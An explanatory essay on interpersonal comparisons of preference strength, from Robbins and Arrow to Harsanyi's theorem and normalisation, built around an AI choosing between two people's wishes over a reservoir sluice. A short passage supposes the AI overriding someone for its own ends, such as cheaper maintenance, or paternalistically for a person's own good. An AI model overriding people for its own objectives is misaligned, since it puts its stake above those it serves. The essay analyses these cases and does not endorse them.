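# When an AI May Override Others' Goals: Comparing How Strongly People Care

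## What preference strength is, and why choices give it no common scale

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one party's gain or loss is larger than another's. People make such judgements constantly, for example when they give up a seat on a train or settle whose turn it is to pick the film. But there is no accepted way to check them, and economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over what they are based on. An AI system that acts among people whose goals conflict will sooner or later have to override someone, which means acting against what that person wants or would choose. An obvious principle is that whoever cares less should give way, but to apply it the AI must know who cares less. Most serious attempts to explain how anyone could know this come from welfare economics, which assesses policies by how people fare under them, and social choice theory, which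 studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

Suppose an AI controls the sluice of a reservoir, and the water is high. Ana tells the AI she wants it lowered because her field, which lies below the bank, is too wet to plough while the water is high. Ben, who lives on the far shore, wants the water kept where it is, but he cannot say why when the AI asks. His goal is opaque, meaning that he cannot state it and the AI cannot reliably infer it from what he does. The AI has to choose between Lower and Keep, and either choice overrides one of them.

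Preference strength is how much a party cares about getting one outcome instead of another. Ana's reasons help the AI see what else might satisfy her, perhaps a drain in the field, and it has no such information about Ben. But having a reason for a preference doesn't make the preference strong, and for all the AI knows, Ben cares more than Ana does.

### From gambles to numbers

Decision theorists use gambles to measure preference strength. If the only possible outcomes are Lower and Keep, they learn only that Ana prefers Lower, because she will always take the gamble with the better chance of it, whether she would sell her house to get it or would barely notice the difference. They can learn more by adding a third outcome. Suppose this is Half, in which the reservoir is half lowered, and Ana ranks it between the other two.

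Let Lower count as 1 for Ana and Keep as 0. The AI offers her a choice between Half for certain and a gamble that gives Lower with some probability and Keep otherwise. If the chance of Lower is 90 per cent, she gambles. If it is 30 per cent, she takes Half. At some chance in between, say 60 per cent, she does not mind which she gets, so Half counts as 0.6, the expected value of the gamble (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). Repeating this for every outcome gives Ana's utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that they represent her preferences, including those between gambles. Roughly, the method works only if she can rank any two gambles, her rankings are not circular, no outcome is so good or bad that its odds stop mattering to her, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles in the same proportion does not change which she prefers.

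Ben can do the same exercise. For him Keep is 1, Lower is 0, and Half might be 0.3. He never has to give a reason, which makes the method attractive when goals are opaque. But he has to make the choices himself, because an AI that does not know what he values about the water cannot safely answer for him.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by 10, Keep scores 10, Half scores 3 and Lower scores 0. A 30 per cent chance of Keep now has an expected value of 3, so he is still indifferent between that gamble and Half. In general, if *u* is a utility function, then *au* + *b* represents exactly the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*. A gamble with expected utility *E* now has expected utility *aE* + *b*, so whichever gamble had the higher expected utility still does. Such changes are called rescalings. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, remarks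 that utilities are "just numbers". No single number represents a person's well-being, just as no single number represents their mass, because the number depends on whether we measure in grams or kilograms.

Rescaling Ana's utilities leaves the step from Keep to Half one and a half times as large as the step from Half to Lower. So a utility function measures how strongly a person prefers one option to another, relative to that person's other preferences. It doesn't provide a common scale for adding two people's numbers together.

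| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben, multiplied by 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The first sum is a tie. In the second, Keep wins easily, though Ben would still make all the same choices. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 20 makes Lower win. Multiplying everyone's numbers by 10 would not change the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares this to switching between inches and centimetres. The result can change when one person's numbers are rescaled and the other's are not, and nothing in either person's choices rules that out. Harsanyi's theorem concerns weighted sums, in which each person's utility is multiplied by a weight before adding. Picking a factor for Ben means picking his weight, and the gambles give no basis for doing so.

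Ben's numbers, multiplied by ten, could describe the same man in smaller units or a man who cares ten times as much about the reservoir. The AI could not find out which is right from his choices, even if it watched them for the rest of his life.

### Robbins, and the retreat to Pareto improvements

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, gave the classic argument that no other evidence could supply the factor. He was attacking an argument that, by his account, most English economists treated as axiomatic. It starts from the premise that the more one has of something, the less one values another unit of it. The more income one has, then, the less one values another pound, so another pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins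 accepted the premise as a claim about how one person ranks successive units, but he objected to using it to compare two people, because he thought this required an assumption that no observation or introspection could ever verify.

Robbins's argument depends on what evidence could settle a disagreement. Suppose two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices. They can ask A, or they can watch what A buys. Now suppose they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000. Asking would not settle this, since A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither person can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science. The theory of exchange doesn't need it. To explain why someone buys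 a loaf for sixpence, an economist asks what else that person could do with sixpence, and doesn't need to know whether the loaf means more to the buyer than the sixpence means to the baker. An AI at a sluice does need the comparison, because Ana and Ben are not trading and one of them will lose.

Robbins knew that people compare satisfactions every day. He took the variety of their assumptions as a sign that they are following conventions. Western democracies, for example, treat people in similar circumstances as capable of equal satisfaction for some purposes. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, Robbins wrote, his hosts could mock or denounce him, but they could not show that he was wrong. For the same reason, no one can show that Ben's factor of ten is wrong.

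Robbins still thought that a society could make such comparisons by treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, and that it could justify this on grounds of convenience or moral obligation. He believed that modern societies that assumed anything else were unstable, but he was indignant at the claim that science had established this equality. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". He also thought that even if someone could measure total satisfaction and show that a policy raised it, this would not settle whether anyone ought to adopt the policy.

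The argument works best against people who present a moral assumption as a finding. It is less convincing as a claim that no evidence bears on the matter. Hardly anyone doubts that a person who loses a home loses more than a person who loses an umbrella, and it seems perverse to treat that judgement as no better supported than the visitor's boast. Still, the judgement depends on a premise about how alike people are inside, and an AI that compares Ana with Ben needs a source for that premise other than their choices.

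By the end of the 1930s, many economists had set interpersonal comparisons aside and adopted a weaker test, in what became known as the "new welfare economics." The test is whether a change is a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Rescaling doesn't change the result, because if Ana's number goes up and Ben's does not go down, the same holds on any other version of their scales. Suppose that the AI could lower the water by either of two valves, one of which shrieks. If both valves work equally well and nobody likes the noise, the AI should use the quiet one, and it can decide this without comparing how much the noise bothers each person.

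The Pareto test can't settle the dispute itself. Going from Keep to Lower makes Ben worse off, and going from Lower to Keep makes Ana worse off. Moving to or from Half also makes one of them worse off, because they rank the three outcomes in opposite orders. Even if a thousand other people wanted the water lowered, the change would not be a Pareto improvement, because it would make Ben worse off.

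An AI that acted only on Pareto improvements would leave the sluice alone. Ben would get his way, but only because the water was high when the AI took over. Had it been low, the same policy would have favoured Ana. The Pareto principle recommends changes that harm nobody and neither recommends nor forbids other changes, so it does not require the AI to leave the sluice alone.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's addition to it

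If strength is out of reach, rankings might be enough. Elections manage without knowing how much anyone cares. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked how far this could go, and published the answer in 1951. He was looking for an aggregation rule, a rule that turns many parties' preferences into one ranking or decision, and he wanted it to meet some modest conditions. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are these:

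- The rule has to work whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It must always deliver a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the rule.
- Its ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences the rule follows regardless of everyone else's.

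Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The fourth condition rules out the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. With four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen voters give option *z* 52 points and option *x* 51. One voter then rearranges their ballot, and the result flips to 52 for *x* and 51 for *z*, even though that voter still ranks *x* above *z* and nobody else has changed their ballot. A voter who understood this could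 submit a false ballot to put *x* ahead of *z*.

Arrow's theorem does not apply when Lower and Keep are the only options, and majority voting meets all of its conditions. But Ana and Ben's votes tie, so majority voting does not settle which option the AI should choose. Once Half is added, the AI needs a rule for three options, and the theorem applies.

Arrow deliberately left out preference strength. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because there is no way to say how much more strongly Ana must want the water lowered to make up for Ben's wanting the opposite. In 1970, Amartya Sen found that giving the rule utility numbers instead of rankings does not by itself avoid the impossibility. The impossibility remains if the rule must give the same verdict whenever somebody rescales one person's numbers separately from the others'.

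*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the reason in a few lines of algebra. Under independence, the rule can use only two numbers per person when it compares two options. Ana's are 1 for Lower and 0 for Keep. Rescaling can turn these into 1,000 and 999, 7 and −400, or any other pair in which Lower has the larger number. A rule that must treat all these pairs alike can use only Ana's ranking of the two options, and Arrow's theorem already covers rules that use only rankings. The gap between Lower and Keep could have been measured against Half, as it was in the gambles, but independence keeps Half out of the comparison.

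Sen and many after him concluded that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) argues that this is slightly too strong. The Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except independence, and so does relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then adds. Neither assumes in advance that one person's welfare is comparable with another's, but Baccelli argues that both still end up comparing people. Relative utilitarianism, for example, uses the fact that Half lies 60 per cent of the way up Ana's scale and 30 per cent of the way up Ben's. That comparison is meaningful because no rescaling can alter it. But it doesn't show that Ana's whole scale is as long as Ben's, so treating the two as equal needs its own defence.

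Baccelli describes one more solution, which keeps independence. If every person's scale has a meaningful zero and all the utilities are positive, a rule can multiply people's utilities together instead of adding them. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten then multiplies every option's score by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. But this rule needs a meaningful zero, and choices between gambles do not provide one.

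### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen also sorted the comparisons that might be possible by what they let an aggregation rule do. The two most important kinds are comparisons of levels ("Ben is worse off with the water low than Ana is with it high") and of differences ("Ben would lose ten times what Ana would gain"). Each kind allows some changes to the numbers and rules out others, and an aggregation rule that respects it must give the same answer after any allowed change.

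| What is comparable between people | Changes to the numbers that must not alter the verdict | What a rule can then do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rescaling each person separately | Given Arrow's other conditions, only follow a dictator |
| Levels | Any change that preserves order, the same for everyone | Favour whoever is worst off |
| Differences | Multiplying everyone by the same number, and adding a separate constant for each | Add up gains and losses |
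| Both | Multiplying everyone by the same number and adding the same constant | Either of these, or add up and settle ties in favour of the worst off |

Adding a constant to one person's numbers shows how much the middle rows differ. If Ben gets 5 extra on both outcomes, Lower and Keep each total 6, so the sum is still a tie. But under a rule based only on the worst-off person, Lower now wins, because Ana is behind whatever happens, with 1 under Lower and 0 under Keep. If Ben loses 5 on both outcomes instead, he is the one behind, and Keep wins. Neither result depends on how much anyone cares about the water. If Ben is worse off because he is poor and ill, Keep wins even if he only faintly prefers it and Ana is desperate for her field. Some people will find that fair, but an AI can't use this rule to determine whose preference is stronger. For that, it needs comparable differences.

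Having both kinds of comparison helps less than one might hope. Blackorby and Bossert report a result by Deschamps and Gevers that applies to three or more people. If a rule must also meet a handful of conditions, such as treating people impartially and ignoring those whom a choice does not affect, it must either favor the larger total whenever totals differ or give absolute priority to the worst off. This rules out a compromise that gives the worse off some extra weight, but not unlimited weight. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise finds that rules that can use both kinds of comparison must stay insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

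Nebel suspects that the framework itself is part of the problem. It treats a doubling of everyone's numbers as a mere change of unit, though the doubling could equally describe a world in which everyone's life is twice as good. It is not obvious that a moral theory must rank options the same way in both cases. So the requirement to ignore rescaling is a substantive principle that a person might reasonably reject, and it does not follow simply from the fact that the choice of unit is arbitrary.

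This seems right, and it limits what the impossibility results can prove. There may be a fact about whether Ben cares ten times as much as Ana, and nothing in Arrow or Sen shows otherwise. But an AI cannot learn that fact from their choices alone, however many it observes. Sen also explored a middle ground in which the factor for Ben is uncertain but lies within limits, so rough comparisons may be enough.

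### Three reasons for overriding someone

How much an AI needs to know about preference strength depends on why it is overriding someone. If it opens the sluice against Ben's wishes, Ben can see the water fall from his window, but he can't tell from that why the AI did it.

The AI might have done it for Ben's own good. Perhaps seepage from the reservoir is weakening the foundations of his house and he refuses to hear about it. The AI would then be weighing Ben's safety against Ben's own wish, so it would not have to match his scale to somebody else's. It would, however, need a view of what is good for Ben that does not simply repeat his choices. Blackorby and Bossert use utility numbers to stand for well-being, and they do not assume that people's preferences follow it. This kind of override is conceivable because preferences and well-being can differ. It is risky because Ben cannot say what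 the high water means to him, so the AI cannot rule out that it means more to him than the house.

The AI might have done it for Ana's sake. In that case, it is claiming either that her gain outweighs Ben's loss or that something else, such as a right or an agreement, entitles her to prevail. The first claim compares differences, so it needs the factor that neither person's choices supply. A survey of Ben's foundations would not be evidence for that claim, just as Ana's wet field is not evidence that low water would be good for Ben.

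Or the AI might have done it for its own ends. Its developers may have trained it to keep maintenance costs down, and a low reservoir is cheaper to maintain. If the AI has preferences that count for anything, the table of utilities needs a column for them, with a scale as arbitrary as Ben's. If it has none, the savings matter only as much as they matter to some person. In both cases the AI has a stake in the result and also chooses the weights.

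## Harsanyi's theorem: adding up preferences with weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known reason to think that an AI can't avoid choosing weights. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved that anyone who ranks social outcomes consistently, and who goes along with people whenever they all agree, ranks those outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This holds even if whoever does the ranking has never thought about weights.

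The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, which means that they meet the conditions for building a utility function out of choices between gambles.
- The social ranking obeys expected utility theory too. At the sluice, this is the AI's own ranking of the things it might do, gambles included.
- The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it ranks higher. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

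Each person therefore has a positive weight, and the AI ranks everything by Ana's weight times Ana's utility plus Ben's weight times Ben's utility.

### The proof

Harsanyi's original proof depends on a lemma that is hard to interpret. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a plainer proof, in which two people divide some fruit. Their proof needs outcomes that can be good or bad for each person regardless of how the other fares. A single water level in the reservoir can't provide these, because Ana's best level is Ben's worst. We can fix this by adding an imaginary wall across the middle of the reservoir and supposing that each of them cares only about the water on their own side. The rest of the proof then carries over, and the three outcomes with the same level on both sides are the original Lower, Half and Keep. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk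 think it fair to use imaginary outcomes like these, since an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely possible. Other proofs don't need them, but may allow more than one set of weights.

The AI's best outcome is now low water on Ana's side and high water on Ben's, which scores 1, and its worst is the reverse, which scores 0. By unanimity, every other outcome falls between these two. As with Ana's utilities, the AI's score for an outcome is therefore the lowest chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, that it would accept in exchange for that outcome. The next step is to find the score it must give to Half, which Ana scores at 0.6 and Ben at 0.3.

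1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both people half-lowered water and tails gives both their worst level. In the second, heads gives Ana half-lowered water and Ben his worst level, while tails gives Ben half-lowered water and Ana her worst. Under either toss, each person has an even chance of half-lowered water and an even chance of their worst level. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the AI must be too.
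2. Look at heads in the second toss. Ana would accept a 60 per cent chance of her best level, and her worst otherwise, in place of half-lowered water. Ben gets his worst level regardless. By unanimity, the AI is indifferent to the swap. If *A* is its score for the outcome in which Ana gets her best level and Ben his worst, heads scores 0.6 × *A*.
3. The same reasoning applies to tails. If *B* is the AI's score for the outcome in which Ben gets his best level and Ana her worst, tails scores 0.3 × *B*.
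4. The two tosses have the same expected score. The first is worth half the score of Half, because its tails outcome scores 0. The second is worth half of 0.6*A* + 0.3*B*. So Half scores 0.6*A* + 0.3*B*.

The same reasoning works for numbers other than 0.6 and 0.3. Every outcome scores *A* times Ana's utility plus *B* times Ben's, so *A* and *B* are the weights. They add up to 1 because the outcome in which both people get their best level scores 1. The addition comes from the arithmetic of expected values, and unanimity lets the AI replace an outcome that affects both people at once with a toss that affects them one at a time.

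### The verdict is whichever weight is larger

Without the wall, Lower gives Ana her best level and Ben his worst, so it scores *A*. Keep scores *B*. The AI should lower the water if Ana's weight is larger and keep it where it is if Ben's is larger.

| | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.4 | Ana 0.5, Ben 0.5 | Ana 0.4, Ben 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Keep | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

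The theorem lets the AI rule out Half, which never has the highest weighted total, whatever the weights. Ana and Ben both prefer a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of Lower and a 35 per cent chance of Keep, which is worth 0.65 to Ana and 0.35 to Ben.

The theorem doesn't help with the main question, because *A* was the AI's own score for Lower, so the weights record a judgment the AI has already made. They do constrain its other judgments. If an AI gives Ana a weight of 0.6 here, it can't give her 0.3 in the next dispute over the same water unless somebody's preferences have changed. But an AI that started from 0.3 could be just as consistent.

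The middle column isn't neutral either. Since we can rescale either person's utilities, a weight means nothing until the scales are fixed. We could even build the weights into the scales and add the utilities without weights, which is how Harsanyi could describe his result as a plain sum. Some rules fix the scales, for example by making everyone's the same length, but they aren't part of the theorem.

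Harsanyi thought the theorem meant that moral agents must act as if they could compare people, even where they had no evidence, just as a rational gambler acts as if every hypothesis had a probability. Philosophers have since disagreed over whether the theorem presupposes interpersonal comparisons or produces them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that it does neither, and the reservoir example supports this, because the AI can have a weight for Ben without any view about how much he cares.

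The weights would follow from a further principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ana with low water is as well off as Ben with high water, and Ana with high water is as well off as Ben with low water, then choosing Lower instead of Keep only swaps their levels of well-being, so the weights must be equal. But the AI would have to know how well off Ana and Ben are compared with each other.

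### When people disagree about the facts

The proof assumed that everyone agreed on the chances. Suppose instead that Ana is 90 per cent sure that tomorrow will be dry, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will rain. The AI offers to lower the water if the day is dry and keep it at its current level if it rains. Ana and Ben each expect to get their way, so both prefer this bet to a fair coin toss between Lower and Keep, and unanimity requires the AI to prefer it too. But if their weights are equal, Lower and Keep have the same score, so the AI must be indifferent between the bet and the toss. If Ana's weight is larger, the AI can respect every such agreement, whether the coin is fair or biased, only by being at least as sure as she is that tomorrow will be dry. If Ben's is larger, the AI must be at least as sure as he is that it will rain.

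The two agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. It is hard to see why the AI should defer to this kind of agreement. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who object to the unanimity premise on these grounds. They hold that people have the final say over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

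An AI could follow their advice by taking utilities from Ana and Ben and probabilities from the best available forecast. That restores the weighted sum, but the AI would sometimes reject a plan that both of them want. The AI would also have to separate Ben's tastes from his beliefs. He may want high water because he wrongly expects a drought in August, and a forecast could then show that he has no reason to want it. Or he may love how it looks, in which case no forecast is relevant. Ben can't say which, and his choices about the sluice could be the same in both cases.

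### Fairness and the coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, that the AI's ranking must follow expected utility theory. If Lower and Keep tie, the theory requires the AI to rank a coin toss between them equal to both. Yet the toss seems fairer, because only the toss gives each person a chance of getting the option they prefer.

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* studies rules that allow for this. The AI uses a range of weightings instead of one, and scores each option by the weighting that gives it the lowest total. If Ana's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and Ben has the rest, Lower and Keep each score 0.4 and the coin toss scores 0.5. Mononen proves that such a ranking usually reveals both the weights and a common scale for the utilities, which a ranking of Harsanyi's kind never does. The simplest case is a rule that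 ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is. As we shift chances from Ana to Ben, the option first rises in the ranking and then falls, and the turning point shows where the rule treats them as equally well off.

This would help someone audit an AI that already has a ranking. It gives no guidance to an AI that still has to form one, because the comparisons an auditor could infer from a ranking would be the ones the AI's designers had put in.

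### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument, which at least says where the weights could come from. Imagine an observer who must choose between Lower and Keep with an equal chance of then becoming Ana or Ben, and who would take on that person's tastes along with their place. The observer has no reason to favour either of them and, Harsanyi thought, would choose as morality requires. (John Rawls later put people behind a similar veil of ignorance, but had them choose by the worst position they might end up in.)

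The observer has to rank four positions: being Ana with the water low, being Ana with it high, and the same two for Ben. Suppose that these are the observer's utilities:

| | Being Ana | Being Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Keep | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The observer prefers keeping the water where it is. The observer agrees with Ana about which level is better for Ana and with Ben about which is better for Ben, but the difference between the two levels is 0.3 when the observer imagines being Ana and 0.7 when the observer imagines being Ben. These differences act as weights. This depends on extended preferences, which cover who one is as well as what happens, such as a preference for being Ben with the water kept over being Ana with it lowered.

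Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think it makes sense to prefer being somebody else, even though nobody can be. People often prefer things that they know won't happen, as when someone who is incurably ill would rather be well. Attitudes can also be about who one is. In an example by the philosopher John Perry, a shopper notices that somebody in the supermarket is spilling sugar, and only later realises that he is the one doing it. He learns something new, though he already knew about the sugar. A preference about being Ana or Ben has the same kind of content. An observer can have such a preference without having amnesia or believing that they could turn into Ben.

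But people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought they wouldn't once people knew enough. In the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) supposes that what a person gets out of a situation depends on their resources and on the genes, education and experience that shaped their tastes. He also supposes that the psychological laws connecting these things are the same for everyone. So two observers who knew those laws and what had made Ben the way he is should agree on what it is like to be Ben by a full reservoir.

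They might agree on that and still disagree about whether they would want it. Greaves and Lederman borrow a case from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values scholarship and Neil values money. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, and Neil would rather be the banker. They would still disagree if each knew the complete history of the other's tastes, because their own histories led them to value different things. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. An observer like Olga might prefer being Ben with the water low to being Ben with the water high, even though Ben himself wants it high.

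Greaves and Lederman turn this into a trilemma for anyone who thinks a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their informed and rational preferences, and who wants to use extended preferences to explain how we can compare two people's well-being.

- Suppose Olga's attitude is rational. A ranking built from such preferences can then put Ben better off with the water low, although he prefers it high, which contradicts the theory that it was meant to rescue.
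- Suppose we require rational preferences never to contradict the facts about who is better off, but still let people disagree about pairs like the academic and the banker. Then any pair they disagree about must be incomparable. A single rational person who sees education as a curse is enough to stop us from saying that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical one without education, and a whole country will supply a dissenter on nearly everything.
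- Suppose we require rational preferences to match those facts exactly. Everyone then agrees, but we are going in a circle, because preferences are rational if they match the facts about well-being, and the facts about well-being are whatever rational preferences say they are.

People who hold other theories of well-being can avoid the trilemma. A hedonist, for instance, could compare Ana's pleasure with Ben's without using extended preferences. The trilemma also allows an individual observer to form a judgement about Ana and Ben, but that judgement is the observer's own. Assuming an equal chance of being anyone removes the observer's self-interest but not the observer's tastes. If an AI is the observer, its weights therefore depend on what it would itself want from being each of them, and an AI with other values would produce different weights from the same facts.

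Harsanyi thought critics had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, though he expected mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. But he imagined a group who claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't move him, however hard he tries to understand it. He might be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi was consoled by the thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. The dispute over the reservoir does, because Ben can't explain what the water means to him, and an observer who can't imagine caring about it will probably underestimate the gap between Ben's two positions.

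### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Suppose that somebody did supply the weights. Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the weighted sum might still not be a sum of anything that matters. Harsanyi's utilities come from gambles. They put outcomes in the right order, assuming that people prefer what is better for them, but equal steps in utility need not be equal steps in welfare. Ana puts Half at 0.6. That could mean that Half gives her 60 per cent of the benefit of Lower. It could also mean that Half gives her only 36 per cent of the benefit, and that she dislikes risk enough to hold out for a 60 per cent chance of Lower before she gambles. (Her utility would then be the square root of her welfare.)

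Gustafsson and Kowalczyk grant that Sen is right. In their example, either two people have five units of well-being each, or the first has ten and the second has none. Total well-being is the same in both outcomes, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the even split has more total utility, about 4.5 against 3.2, and ranks higher under Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and utilitarianism would be false.

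They point out that, given impartiality, the right attitude to risk within one life still determines the right attitude to inequality between lives. If Ana is right to accept less well-being on average in return for safety, a society is right to accept a smaller total in return for equality.

To get from there to utilitarianism, one can add Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. This looks wrong at first, since it implies that taking a fair double-or-quits bet on all one's well-being is as good as declining it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the hypothesis indirectly. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and if there has to be a single attitude, risk neutrality stands out for its symmetry. This defence is weak, because they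 themselves find it incredible that everyone must share one attitude, and a sceptic could take that as a reason to give up one of the premises.

Greaves has a better reply. Whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If "twice as much better off" was equally unsettled before decision theory, then Harsanyi proposed a measure of well-being rather than overlooking the true one, much as physicists after relativity had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass". The reply depends on that premise, and Sen believed that he could judge gaps in welfare by introspection, without any gambles. There are also rival proposals. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one.

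If the AI aims to respect what people want, it can leave much of this argument to utilitarians, but it must remember that Ana's 0.6 may partly reflect her caution. Even a complete answer to Sen would settle only how the numbers should be spaced for one person. Greaves accepts, but sets aside, the separate objection that Harsanyi has shown at most that the good is a weighted sum of well-being, without determining the weights.

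### An exchange about justification

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explained many of these ideas in a post called "Comparing Utilities". A commenter objected, much as Robbins might have, that people may compare others however they like, but that picking an aggregation function doesn't justify violating someone's preferences.

Demski answered with Harsanyi's theorem. Anyone who favours Pareto improvements and chooses consistently acts as though they had assigned weights to other people, so the only question left is which weights to use. For example, someone who refuses to compare different people's lives has no basis for choosing between a charity that saves a few lives in Argentina and one that saves many in Brazil. They may end up giving to neither, even though they would rather give to either one than keep the money.

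The commenter did have opinions about such cases, but regarded them as personal preferences about other people, formed without any access to what those people prefer. In practice, the commenter gave people less weight the more distant they felt, roughly following an inverse-square law of "empathetic distance". Demski replied that access isn't necessary, because someone can coherently try to respect preferences they know only imperfectly and treat the theorem as an ideal to approximate. Demski also denied having claimed that anyone could justify their weights to others, and allowed that each altruist might have a different set. The commenter had thought Demski meant that everyone ought to share one set, and was content with the weaker claim.

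Demski is right that an AI can't escape trade-offs by declining to think about them. If it consistently ranks leaving the water alone above lowering it, it gives Ben the larger weight. To avoid assigning weights, it has to reject one of the theorem's premises, and two ways of doing so aren't obviously irrational. It might hold that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either, which violates the requirement that it can rank any two options. Or it might hold that Ben has a right that no chance of a benefit to Ana could outweigh, which violates the requirement that odds always matter.

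The commenter is right about justification. If we apply the inverse-square law to people's actual utilities, it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but so would weighting those utilities by height. When Ben asks why his preference counted for less than Ana's, the AI can't answer by citing the theorem, because the theorem is equally consistent with the opposite weights.

Demski's point about imperfect knowledge holds for some kinds of uncertainty. If the AI is only 80 per cent sure that Ben wants the water kept, it can account for that by taking an expected value. Uncertainty about how much he cares is harder to handle, because the AI has to choose a unit of concern before it can take an average, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that Ben cares ten times as much as Ana and that he cares a tenth as much. If it uses Ana's concern as the unit, Ben's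 expected concern is 5.05 and Keep wins, but if it uses Ben's concern as the unit, Ana's expected concern is 5.05 and Lower wins.

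## Giving everyone an equal scale: range and variance normalisation

The AI could not average over its uncertainty about Ben because it had no unit that applied to both him and Ana. Normalisation supplies one by rescaling every party's utility function so that all of them share some feature, such as their range. It then adds the results. This rule sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open, and it needs only Ana's and Ben's preferences, which the AI can measure with gambles.

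Range normalisation, or the zero-one rule, sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, and places everything else in proportion:

*range score of x* = (*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) ÷ (*u*(best) − *u*(worst))

Variance normalisation looks at the spread of all the party's utilities instead of the two ends:

*variance score of x* = (*u*(*x*) − mean) ÷ standard deviation

To get the standard deviation, we take each outcome's distance from the mean, square these distances, average them and take the square root. The average before the square root is the variance. Informal explanations sometimes divide by the variance instead, which is a mistake because the scores then depend on the arbitrary units again. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, his standard deviation becomes 10 times larger and his scores don't change. But his variance becomes 100 times larger, so dividing by it would cut his scores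 to a tenth.

If there are only two options and two people, Ana and Ben, who prefer opposite ones, the options always tie under both rules. Range normalisation gives the options scores of 1 and 0 for Ana and 0 and 1 for Ben. Variance normalisation gives them 1 and −1 for Ana and −1 and 1 for Ben. These scores stay the same however badly either of them wants to win. With more people, the option that more of them prefer wins under both rules.

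The two rules give different results once Half is an option. Under the range rule, Half's scores add up to 0.9, and Lower and Keep still tie at 1. Under the variance rule, the gap between Lower and Keep is 2.43 standard deviations for Ana and 2.39 for Ben, so Lower narrowly wins. Ana puts Half closer to the middle of her scale than Ben does, so her utilities are slightly less spread out and the rule stretches them slightly more.

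### Dhillon and Mertens's axioms for the zero-one rule

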